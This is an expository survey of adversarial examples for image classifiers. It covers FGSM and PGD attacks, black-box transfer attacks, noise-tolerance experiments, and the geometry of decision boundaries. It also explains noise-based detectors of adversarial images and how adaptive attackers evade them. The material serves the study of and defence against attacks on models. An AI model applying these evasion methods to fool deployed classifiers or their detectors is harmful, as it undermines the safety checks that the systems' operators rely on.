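# Shared adversarial regions and random noise: why adversarial examples transfer between models

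## Adversarial examples, transfer and the shared-region hypothesis

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted each colour value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with high confidence, though the two versions look the same to a person.

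An adversarial example made to fool one model also often fools another that its maker has never seen, which is called transfer. One explanation is that such examples lie in large regions of input space that different models misclassify in the same way. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in an input space with that many dimensions. A classifier divides this space into classes along decision boundaries, and an adversarial example is a point close to a correctly classified image but on the wrong side of a boundary.

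### Budgets and attacks

Closeness needs a definition. Write $r$ for the perturbation, the list of changes added to the clean image $x$. Two measures of its size dominate the literature, the max norm and the Euclidean norm:

$$\|r\|_\infty=\max_i |r_i|,\qquad \|r\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

A budget $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on one norm of the perturbation. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to four of the 255 steps. Changing every value by the full 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 6.1. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 6.1 could instead flip about 37 values from one extreme to the other and leave the rest unchanged. Budgets in different norms therefore allow quite different attacks, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

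Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why a tiny change to an input is enough to fool a model. A linear model scores an input $x$ by the sum $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Adding a perturbation $r$ to the input changes the score by $w^\top r$. If the attacker sets each $r_i$ to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to match the sign of $w_i$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of dimensions. No single value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but across 150,528 values the total change in score is large. Random noise of the same size has no comparable effect, because its expected product with $w$ is zero.

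Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. In a 2014 experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, this one step with $\epsilon=0.25$ made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

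Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

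An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, $f(x')\neq y$, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand.

### Attacking a model that nobody can inspect

Both formulas need the gradient of the model under attack, which the owner of a private system has no reason to share. Transfer lets an attacker work without that gradient. The attacker starts with a source model, which is either a public model for the same task or one the attacker trains, perhaps on labels obtained by querying the private system. The attacker then runs PGD on the source model and submits the resulting examples to the private system, the target model. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that also succeed on the target.

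Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" and observed transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their targeted attack took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the perturbation $r$ of smallest Euclidean norm such that $f(x+r)=l$ and $x+r$ was still a valid image. They then tested the resulting images on networks with other architectures and on networks trained on a disjoint part of the data, using images with added Gaussian noise as a baseline. The other networks misclassified many of the adversarial images, even when the training sets were disjoint, so overfitting to one particular training set cannot fully explain transfer.

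Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would almost never hit. But these pockets had to be everywhere, because their search found one near nearly every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are dense among the reals even though a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational.

### From pockets to regions

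A year later Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this picture makes transfer hard to explain, because if adversarial examples occur only at very precise locations, there is no reason for two separately trained networks to share them. They argued instead, from the linear argument, that a perturbation only needs to have a positive dot product with the gradient and be large enough. They took an MNIST digit, moved it along the FGSM direction, and plotted the network's scores for all ten classes as $\epsilon$ varied. The network's classifications stayed wrong over long, continuous ranges of $\epsilon$.

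Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether models choose the same wrong answer, as they would be expected to if they shared a linear component. When their deep network and a plain linear (softmax) classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial-basis-function network, which responds only near learned centres and is much less linear. They acknowledged that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

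The evidence did not fully support the conclusion that adversarial regions are *broad*. The plot follows a single line, and a region can extend far along one line while being narrow in other directions. The claim of breadth in those directions rested on the dot-product argument, which requires a long enough step. A direction only weakly aligned with the gradient may need a step far beyond any reasonable perturbation limit. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025), on attacks against the image-segmentation model SAM, still cites earlier studies for the view that overlapping adversarial subspaces are the main driver of transfer.

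### Three meanings of "adversarial subspace"

That phrase now covers three different objects.

In linear algebra, a subspace is the span of a set of directions, meaning every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the term in nearly this sense in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They looked for as many mutually orthogonal adversarial perturbations as they could find at one clean image, and about 25 of these transferred on average between two small MNIST networks. But a span cannot consist entirely of adversarial perturbations, because it contains the zero perturbation, which leaves the clean image unchanged. It also contains $-r$ for every $r$, and to a first approximation $-r$ lowers the loss by as much as $r$ raises it.

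*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) ranks directions at an input by how strongly the model's output probabilities change along them. It defines sharing as the overlap between the source model's top $k$ directions and the target's. On average, a random direction from the source's top $k$ then changes the target's output strongly when the overlap is large and the target is sensitive along all of its own top $k$.

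More often people mean a region, which is a connected set of misclassified inputs near a clean input. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, draw one such region for each model, with varying overlap, and quote the figure of 25 dimensions in the same discussion. But a region of this kind is not 25-dimensional. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so any adversarial example strictly past the boundary is surrounded by a ball, possibly minute, that extends in all 150,528 dimensions and in which the model still gives the wrong answer.

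The remaining sense is a cone, the set of perturbations within some angle of a given one, usually the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues required each perturbation to satisfy $r^\top\nabla_x L\geq\gamma$ with $\|r\|_2\leq\epsilon$. Among perturbations of length $\epsilon$, those that qualify form a cone around the gradient, where the cosine of the angle to the gradient is at least $\gamma/(\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2)$. Mądry and colleagues objected in 2017 that such a view does not cover some attacks, since PGD also found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the gradient was negative, which places them outside any cone of this kind.

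Gaussian noise changes every dimension at once, so adding it to an adversarial example tests the adversarial region directly. It gives only indirect evidence about the number of directions in a span or the angle of a cone.

### How researchers test transfer now

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks and compares them under a single protocol that is fairly typical of ordinary practice. The usual source is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The targets are seven other standard classifiers, four of them vision transformers (a newer architecture), and five defended systems. The attacker perturbs 1,000 images within a max-norm limit of 16/255, using ten gradient steps, or 300 for a targeted attack. An untargeted attack succeeds when the target's prediction differs from the true label.

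In this benchmark, FGSM fooled the source model on 49.2% of images and its iterated version on 99.6%. On ViT, one of the transformers, single-step FGSM did better, with 11.9% against 7.5% for the iterated version. Near-perfect success on the source is a very poor guide to success on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already mentioned the suspicion that some strong attacks overfit the model they are made on.

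The protocol has weaknesses that matter when a transfer rate is used as evidence of shared regions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a perturbation of 16/255 can damage the image so much that many models fail on it without sharing a particular weakness. They therefore recommend a budget of 4/255 for the main test and targeted attacks at 16/255 for a second test, because general damage rarely produces one chosen wrong label.

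They also keep only images that every model under comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the adversarially trained target, a model trained on adversarial examples as a defence, has a failure rate of 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under the iterated attack and 40.6% under a variant with momentum. Because the rate hardly changes with the attack, most of these failures are probably images the model would have got wrong anyway.

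*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested transfer attacks on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with perturbations limited to 4/255. It counted an attack as successful only if it changed the target model's answer. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended target, but only 2.17% of the time against a target with a defence from 2020. Generating the examples on a robust source model raised the success rate against robust targets by about six percentage points on average, but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended target.

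The 2026 results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues extend this pattern. They found that adversarial examples can transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture when only one is robust, but transfer more readily between robust models of different architectures. To compare targets that differ in robustness, they divided the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack made directly on the target. Transfer was also very high among purifiers, defences that clean an image before classifying it, averaging 80.4% at 4/255. What models share therefore depends heavily on their training or defences.

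### The hypothesis as four claims

The idea that links noise to transfer packs four claims together, and each can fail while others stand:

1. Adversarial regions are large.
2. Different models share them, in the sense that much of the source's region at a given image also lies in the target's.
3. The amount of random noise an adversarial example can take and still be adversarial on the source (its noise tolerance) measures the size of the region around it.
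4. Adversarial examples with higher noise tolerance transfer more often.

Researchers need only one model to test whether adversarial regions are large. They can follow lines through input space, count independent adversarial directions, or sample points around an adversarial example. These tests don't show whether models share the regions, since two models could each have a large region near the same image but in different directions from it.

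Testing whether two models share adversarial regions requires probing both at the same clean image. A transfer rate is indirect evidence at best, because large perturbation budgets can raise it and because transfer has rival explanations, such as models relying on the same fragile features of the data. Cox and Bunzel consider mapping the overlap infeasible and propose choosing source models by a similarity score on internal activations, which is only a proxy for the overlap. The direct evidence is also narrow. Djilani and colleagues list the datasets behind ten theories of transfer, and the largest image dataset listed for the adversarial-subspace theory is MNIST.

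The claim that noise tolerance measures the size of an adversarial region is geometric, and testing it requires a measure of size that does not depend on noise. The claim could fail when an example has barely crossed a flat boundary into a very large region. Even faint noise pushes such an example back about half the time, so its tolerance is tiny despite the region's size, because it has little depth, the distance back to the boundary.

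The last claim is an empirical prediction, and it could be true even if noise tolerance has nothing to do with the region's size, because an example's depth in the region might raise both its tolerance and its transfer. It could also be false while the other three claims are true, if the most tolerant examples lie in the part of the region that only the source misclassifies. Testing it requires measuring the correlation between tolerance and transfer across individual examples, made on one source and tried on targets that played no part in making them. The examples also need the same perturbation budget. Wiyatno and colleagues note that larger perturbations often transfer better, and a larger perturbation can also carry an example deeper past the source's boundary, so a mixture of perturbation sizes could produce the correlation by itself.

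## The first noise probes of adversarial images

One of the earliest uses of random noise on adversarial images was an attempt to repair them. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first assumed that a network's "blind spots" were small, so that a little extra noise would move an adversarial image out of one and back into its correct class. On MNIST digits, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and every hidden layer of a convolutional network corrected a little over 35% of the adversarial images, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones. No amount of noise brought the error rate on adversarial images down to the rate on clean images, and Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots were relatively large.

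A wide Gaussian blur worked better, cutting the same network's error on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8%, though it raised the error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%. Gu and Rigazio thought that most of the perturbation was fine detail, which a blur smooths away. Random noise leaves the perturbation in place and moves the image in an unrelated direction, so noise of the same length as the perturbation rarely undoes it. An image that stays adversarial after noise is added therefore lies in a region that extends some distance in random directions, but the region's edge may still be very close in the direction of the clean image.

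### The experiment of Tabacof and Valle

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used noise to investigate whether adversarial images were isolated points or filled large, compact regions. They thought isolated points would be much less worrying.

They tested three classifiers. Two classified MNIST digits: a logistic regression, which is a linear model, with a test error of about 7.5%, and a convolutional network with an error of 0.8%. The third was OverFeat, a convolutional network that came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest.

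The attack was targeted. For each clean image $X$ they drew a wrong label at random and, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done, searched for a small distortion $D$ (their word for the perturbation), the one that minimised

$$\|D\| + C\cdot H(p,p^A).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output probabilities $p$ for the image $X+D$ and a target $p^A$ that puts all the probability on the wrong label. A larger $C$ puts more weight on fooling the classifier, and a smaller one puts more weight on keeping the distortion small. They used bisection to find the smallest $C$ at which the attack still worked. Images made this way have probably only just crossed the decision boundary, so they have little depth.

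Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For MNIST, they started from 125 different images of digits. For ImageNet, they used five classes, five photographs from each class and five wrong labels for each photograph, so the ImageNet results are based on only 25 photographs.

They then added Gaussian noise to every pixel $x_i$ independently:

$$x_i'=\mathrm{clamp}(x_i+e_i),\qquad e_i\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\lambda\sigma^2).$$

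Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the pixel values in that image's distortion, and the clamp keeps the result within the valid range. At $\lambda=1$ the noise has, on average, the same Euclidean length as the distortion. Tabacof and Valle varied $\lambda$ from $2^{-5}$ to $2^5$. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the variance, the noise's standard deviation ranged from about 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the distortion.

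At each noise level, they made 100 noisy copies of the adversarial image and 100 of the clean original, then ran the classifier on all of them. Their main measure was the share of copies that kept the label of the image they came from.

### What the probes found

Tabacof and Valle needed noise with a much higher variance than the adversarial distortion to move the images completely out of the adversarial region, especially with OverFeat. The images therefore did not behave like isolated points, which would have lost their adversarial labels under even the faintest noise.

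The OverFeat result needs careful reading because the noise was scaled relative to the adversarial distortion. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the distortions that fooled OverFeat had an average standard deviation of 1.9, against 18.3 for the logistic regression and 23.0 for the MNIST network. Even the strongest noise on OverFeat therefore had a standard deviation of only about 11, less than half that of the *distortion* on the MNIST network. OverFeat's adversarial images tolerated a lot of noise relative to a very small perturbation, which is a weaker finding than a large region in absolute terms. Tabacof and Valle judged the MNIST classifiers to be more resilient than OverFeat.

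Clean images were much more stable than adversarial images under the same noise. Adversarial regions were not isolated, but were less well-behaved than the regions around correctly classified images.

Noise tolerance also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. Some adversarial images lost their label under weak noise, while others kept it even at the strongest setting. For nearly every image on OverFeat at $\lambda=1$, either all 100 copies kept the label or all 100 lost it. So a single image's tolerance depends little on which noise is drawn, which makes it easier to correlate tolerance with transfer image by image.

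The all-or-nothing pattern also suggests something about the shape of the adversarial region. If the only nearby boundary were flat, zero-centred noise of any strength would leave at least half the copies on the adversarial side. So where all 100 copies changed label, the boundary must curve around the adversarial image, or several boundaries must lie close to it.

Weak noise sent a larger share of adversarial images back to the correct class on the MNIST logistic regression than on the MNIST convolutional network. Under strong noise, the logistic regression levelled off with more images still adversarial than on the convolutional network. Flat boundaries would produce both effects, because weak noise already returns about half the copies of a barely adversarial image and stronger noise can't return many more.

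This means that a single tolerance figure can rank two models either way, depending on the noise level at which it is taken.

Tabacof and Valle also varied the kind of noise. Most pixel changes in the distortions were small and a few were very large, so their values had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of tail heaviness, is zero for a Gaussian and averaged 6.5 for OverFeat's distortions, 7.8 for the logistic regression's and 17.6 for the MNIST network's. They drew new noise from the observed values of each distortion, which kept the heavy tails but scrambled the positions. On OverFeat, this noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise of the same variance. On MNIST, the two kinds changed about as many labels as each other, even though the MNIST network's distortions had the heaviest tails.

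Heavy tails alone therefore can't account for the difference. In a linear model they should hardly matter, because the change in the score is a sum of many independent contributions, which is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual values. OverFeat's sensitivity to the kind of noise suggests that its response is distinctly nonlinear. Tabacof and Valle did not isolate the effect of a perturbation's spatial arrangement, since both kinds of noise destroy it.

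In their conclusion, they suggested that the dense regions partly explain transfer. If an adversarial image lies well inside a dense region, a second model with a slightly different boundary will probably misclassify it too. This was a conjecture, because they did not measure transfer. They could have given each of their two classifiers for the same digits the other's 125 adversarial images, but they analysed each classifier separately. Later work on image-retrieval networks took up the same idea and used noise to estimate the size of the region.

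### Telling clean and adversarial images apart by noise

Clean images are more stable under noise than adversarial ones, which several groups saw as a possible basis for a defence. Their detectors add noise to an incoming image and flag the image as adversarial if the model's output changes too much. The details of these detectors show how the stability of clean and adversarial images differs.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, looked at the scores a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. Let $y$ be the class the network has chosen for an image $x$, let $z$ be some other class, and let $\eta$ be the noise. They computed

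$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big],$$

which is positive if the noise moves the scores away from $y$ and towards $z$. They averaged this over many noisy copies and standardised it by how the same quantity behaves on clean training images. If the result passed a threshold for any class $z$, the test flagged the image. In a clean image, noise tends to move the scores in no particular direction. In an adversarial image it tends to move them towards the true class.

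In 2019 this test caught 93.8% to 99.1% of PGD examples on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks. It wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of clean images. Roth and colleagues then tried an attacker who knew about the test and optimised each perturbation over 100 noisy copies. Detection on the CIFAR-10 networks fell to 71.4–81.3%, and false alarms rose to 2.8–4.5%.

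Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images lie farther from the nearest decision boundary, on average, than clean ones. On CIFAR-10 the mean Euclidean distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for clean ones. Distance to the nearest boundary is therefore a poor guide to how an image responds to noise.

Adversarial images differ from clean ones in their surroundings. Roth and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over planes that contained the perturbation and a random direction perpendicular to it. They found the adversarial image inside a narrowing, cone-like region with the true class on either side, so random steps from it tend to raise the true class's score. A clean image is closer to its nearest boundary than an adversarial image is, but random steps rarely lead toward that boundary.

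They also found that as they added noise to adversarial images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class, but on average it never became the highest. An adversarial image can therefore remain misclassified even when its scores drift clearly. Such an image has a high noise tolerance by Tabacof and Valle's measure, which counted labels, but the test of Roth and colleagues would still flag it.

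Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, used a simpler measure, the total change in the predicted probabilities $h$ when they added Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$\Delta=\|h(x)-h(x+\eta)\|_1.$$

On ImageNet, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise at this level barely changes predictions on clean photographs. $\Delta$ alone was enough to separate adversarial images from clean ones when attackers did not account for the detector.

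An attacker can also make $\Delta$ part of the attack, as Yu and colleagues did themselves on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-101 network. After about 100 gradient steps, the adversarial images' values of $\Delta$ began to overlap with those of clean photographs and then to fall below them, which means the adversarial images became more stable under noise than real photographs.

The images were stable under noise because they lay far from the decision boundary. As $\Delta$ fell, it took more gradient steps to move the image into another randomly chosen class. Clean photographs needed very few steps, so Yu and colleagues added a second check that rejects any image from which a boundary is too hard to reach. Together the checks caught 97.6% of PGD examples from an attacker unaware of the detector, at a max-norm budget of 0.03 and a 5% false-alarm rate. With a budget of 0.1 and an attacker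 who tried to pass both checks, the worst-case detection rate was 49%, with false alarms on 20% of clean images. The noise check alone caught as few as 6.6% in that setting.

An attack that optimises for noise tolerance therefore also increases depth, so better transfer from such an attack would not show which of the two was responsible.

The network that Yu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a tenth of the ImageNet figure, and they advised against using the detector on such data. The noise tolerance of clean images therefore varies a good deal with the model and its training data. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reports that later attacks completely broke many published detectors.

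*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this difference. It compares a network's predictions on a medical image before and after adding weak Gaussian noise, and treats a marked shift as a sign of attack.

### When adversarial images are the more stable ones

More recently, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, studied noise in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to written class names. They measured how far noise moves an image's embedding, the list of numbers by which CLIP represents the image. Uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per value moved PGD adversarial images *less* than clean ones, the opposite of the earlier pattern. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". Only stronger noise moved the adversarial images disproportionately far.

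In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) followed the two curves across a wider range of noise and eight datasets. At low noise, adversarial images were slightly more stable than clean ones. As the noise increased, the curves crossed, and the adversarial images then moved much further. The same pattern held for Gaussian noise, changes of colour and geometry, and attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

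This is consistent with the 2015 result, because Tabacof and Valle counted only labels, and an embedding can move a lot without the label changing. When Malik and colleagues looked at labels, they found that noise of up to 4/255 gave no effective protection against examples made with a budget of 4/255, while noise of up to 48/255, twelve times the budget, restored a good part of the accuracy. On this much newer kind of model too, moving an adversarial image out of its region takes noise well above the size of the perturbation.

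Malik and colleagues suggest that an adversarial image lies in a small region of its own, and that weak noise leaves it there while strong noise pushes it out. They also found that the gap between clean and adversarial images largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. The extra sensitivity of adversarial images to strong noise therefore depends on how the model was trained.

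## What tolerance to random noise measures

Tabacof and Valle took the survival of adversarial images under random noise as evidence that such images fill large regions. The strength of this evidence depends on how random noise moves a point relative to a decision boundary, which can be calculated exactly when the boundary is flat.

### An example behind a flat boundary

Suppose an adversarial example lies at depth $D$ behind a flat boundary, and the model misclassifies everything on that side. Let $n$ be the boundary's normal, the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the adversarial side. Now add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each of the $d$ input values independently. Movement parallel to the boundary cannot bring the example back, so only the component $n^\top\eta$ matters. This component is also Gaussian with standard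 deviation $s$, because $n$ has length 1. The example returns to the correct side when the component falls below $-D$, so

$$P(\text{return})=\Phi(-D/s),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $t$. The example returns 2.3% of the time when $D/s=2$, 15.9% when it is 1 and 30.9% when it is 0.5. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

We can define an example's noise tolerance as the noise level at which 1% of its noisy copies return across the boundary. Behind a flat boundary, this level is $s=D/2.33$, where $D$ is the example's depth, so ranking examples by noise tolerance is the same as ranking them by depth. The size of the region doesn't affect the ranking, because all the examples lie in the same half-space.

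When noise is scaled to the length of the perturbation, as in the 2015 probes, its effect depends on the number of dimensions. Noise with standard deviation $s$ has a typical length of $s\sqrt d$, so noise of a given length moves an example less in any one direction when there are more dimensions. OverFeat takes 146,523 input values. Suppose an attack on it has a distortion of length $\ell$ and overshoots the boundary by $D=0.01\ell$. Noise as long as the distortion has $s=\ell/383$, which gives $D/s\approx3.8$ and a return probability of less than 0.01%. Nearly every such image would keep its wrong label in all 100 noisy copies.

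For an MNIST digit, which has 784 input values, the same 1% overshoot gives a $D/s$ of only 0.28, and 39% of the copies return. Dimension alone could therefore make OverFeat's adversarial images look much more tolerant, relative to their distortions, than MNIST's. This is an inference from the flat-boundary formula, and Tabacof and Valle did not calculate it.

Survival under noise shows that the model misclassifies most points at that distance in random directions, but the region could still be very thin. If there were a second flat boundary on the far side of the OverFeat example, also at a distance of $0.01\ell$, the region would be a slab only 2% as thick as the distortion is long. Noise of length $\ell$ would still move the example out of it only about 0.01% of the time.

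Even a cube with every face only $0.013\ell$ from the example would keep about 92% of the noisy copies, because the noise rarely changes any value by more than $5s$. A second model's boundary would need to shift by only just over 1% of the distortion's length to leave the example outside. The slab and the cube are thought experiments, but they show that high noise tolerance alone is not evidence that a region is large in every direction.

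### Random directions and curved boundaries

Real decision boundaries are curved, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much they can curve before the flat-boundary analysis stops holding. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already compared random and adversarial noise for linear classifiers.

Fawzi and colleagues considered a subspace $\mathcal S$ of $m$ randomly chosen directions and asked how long a perturbation within it must be to change the label. With $m=1$ this is random noise along a single line. With larger $m$ it is what they called semi-random noise, where chance picks the subspace and an attacker picks the best perturbation inside it. Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation in any direction that changes the label, and $r^*_{\mathcal S}$ the shortest within the subspace. For a linear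 classifier they proved that, with high probability,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac dm}\,\|r^*\|_2\;\le\;\|r^*_{\mathcal S}\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac dm}\,\|r^*\|_2 .$$

The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from projecting the boundary's normal onto the subspace. A random $m$-dimensional subspace captures about $m/d$ of the normal's squared length, so the boundary is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times farther away within the subspace. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

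The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the failure probability, but not on $d$. Both are close to 1 when $m$ is a few hundred. The bounds are very loose when $m=1$, because a single random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. For one pair of classes, the bounds at $m=1$ that hold with probability at least 90% are about 0.31 and 33 times $\sqrt d\,\|r^*\|_2$.

For nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes. At each boundary point they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side allows less room. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The result extends to curved boundaries, with extra factors of 0.875 in the lower bound and 1.45 in the upper, if every nearby wrong class $k$ satisfies

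$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac md,$$

where $r^k$ is the shortest perturbation that takes the input across the boundary with class $k$.

A rough calculation explains the $m/d$. To reach a flat boundary at distance $D$, a perturbation in the random subspace must have length about $t=D\sqrt{d/m}$. Over that length, a boundary of curvature $\kappa$ bends away from its tangent plane by about $\kappa t^2/2=\kappa D^2d/(2m)$. This is small compared with $D$ only if $\kappa D$ is small compared with $m/d$.

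This condition is strict for a single random direction. With 150,528 input values, the radius of curvature would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Because $\kappa$ is hard to estimate in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries instead of measuring it directly. The boundaries were nearly straight except where those of two different classes met. Using the curvature from one set of these drawings, they found that the condition held for $m=d/1000$, which is still about 150 dimensions for an input of that size.

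In 2016 tests on four networks, with 1,000 images each, the average distance within random subspaces was 1.00 to 1.10 times the value that $\sqrt{d/m}$ predicts, for subspaces down to a hundredth of the input dimension. The theorem holds at any input, including an adversarial example, where $\|r^*\|_2$ is the example's depth, but the experiments used ordinary test images.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) have since measured curvature directly in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Near clean images, the boundaries curved more within subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Random noise therefore mostly tests the flatter directions. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, so two models with the same architecture can have quite differently shaped boundaries when given the same noise test.

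Gentle curvature can still matter a great deal when noise moves an example in every direction at once. Suppose the boundary bends around the adversarial example with an average curvature $\bar\kappa$, spread over many directions. Noise of length $\ell$ then brings the boundary closer by about $\bar\kappa\ell^2/2$, and the return probability becomes roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D-\bar\kappa\ell^2/2}{s}\right).$$

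For the OverFeat example at depth $0.01\ell$, an average radius of curvature of $50\ell$ cancels the depth, so half the copies return. Almost all return if the radius is $25\ell$, and almost none do if the boundary is flat. This sharp switch could explain OverFeat's all-or-nothing pattern in the 2015 probes. On MNIST, $s$ is a much larger fraction of $\ell$, so by the same formula the change should be more gradual, as Tabacof and Valle found. The explanation is a conjecture, because nobody measured the curvature of OverFeat's boundaries around those images.

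### From errors in noise to distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flat-boundary formula in the other direction. They started from clean images and asked how close the nearest error must be, given how often a model fails in noise. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, a flat boundary lies at a distance of

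$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% at $s=0.1$ implies that the boundary is 0.23 from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A model can classify 99% of these noisy copies correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to the clean image.

To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image was misclassified 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

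One limit of the method is that the error rate for one class doesn't show how close errors of another class are. At $s=0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of their panda picture "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary with that class 0.246 away. PGD found a poodle error at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error only 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

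Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error region of any shape. It bounds the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error by $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality for a half-space. The same inequality applies to an adversarial example, with the region of correct answers in place of the error region. If 1% of its noisy copies return to the correct class, at least half of all the copies lie within $2.33s$ of that class. For noise of length $\ell$ on OverFeat, this is 0.6% of $\ell$. So copies that keep the wrong label can still be very close to the correct class, even if the boundary is not flat.

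Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-generated drawings to tell whether a curve crosses itself. PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.15 cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed roughly 90% of the adversarial errors. At a standard deviation of 0.08, a level they used, a 1% error rate under noise would put a flat decision boundary 0.19 away, just beyond the attack's budget of 0.15.

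Noise tolerance can be a poor proxy for the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist small max-norm perturbations. In Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The trained network seems to have learned to threshold its pixels, which protects it from small changes to every pixel but not from large changes to some.

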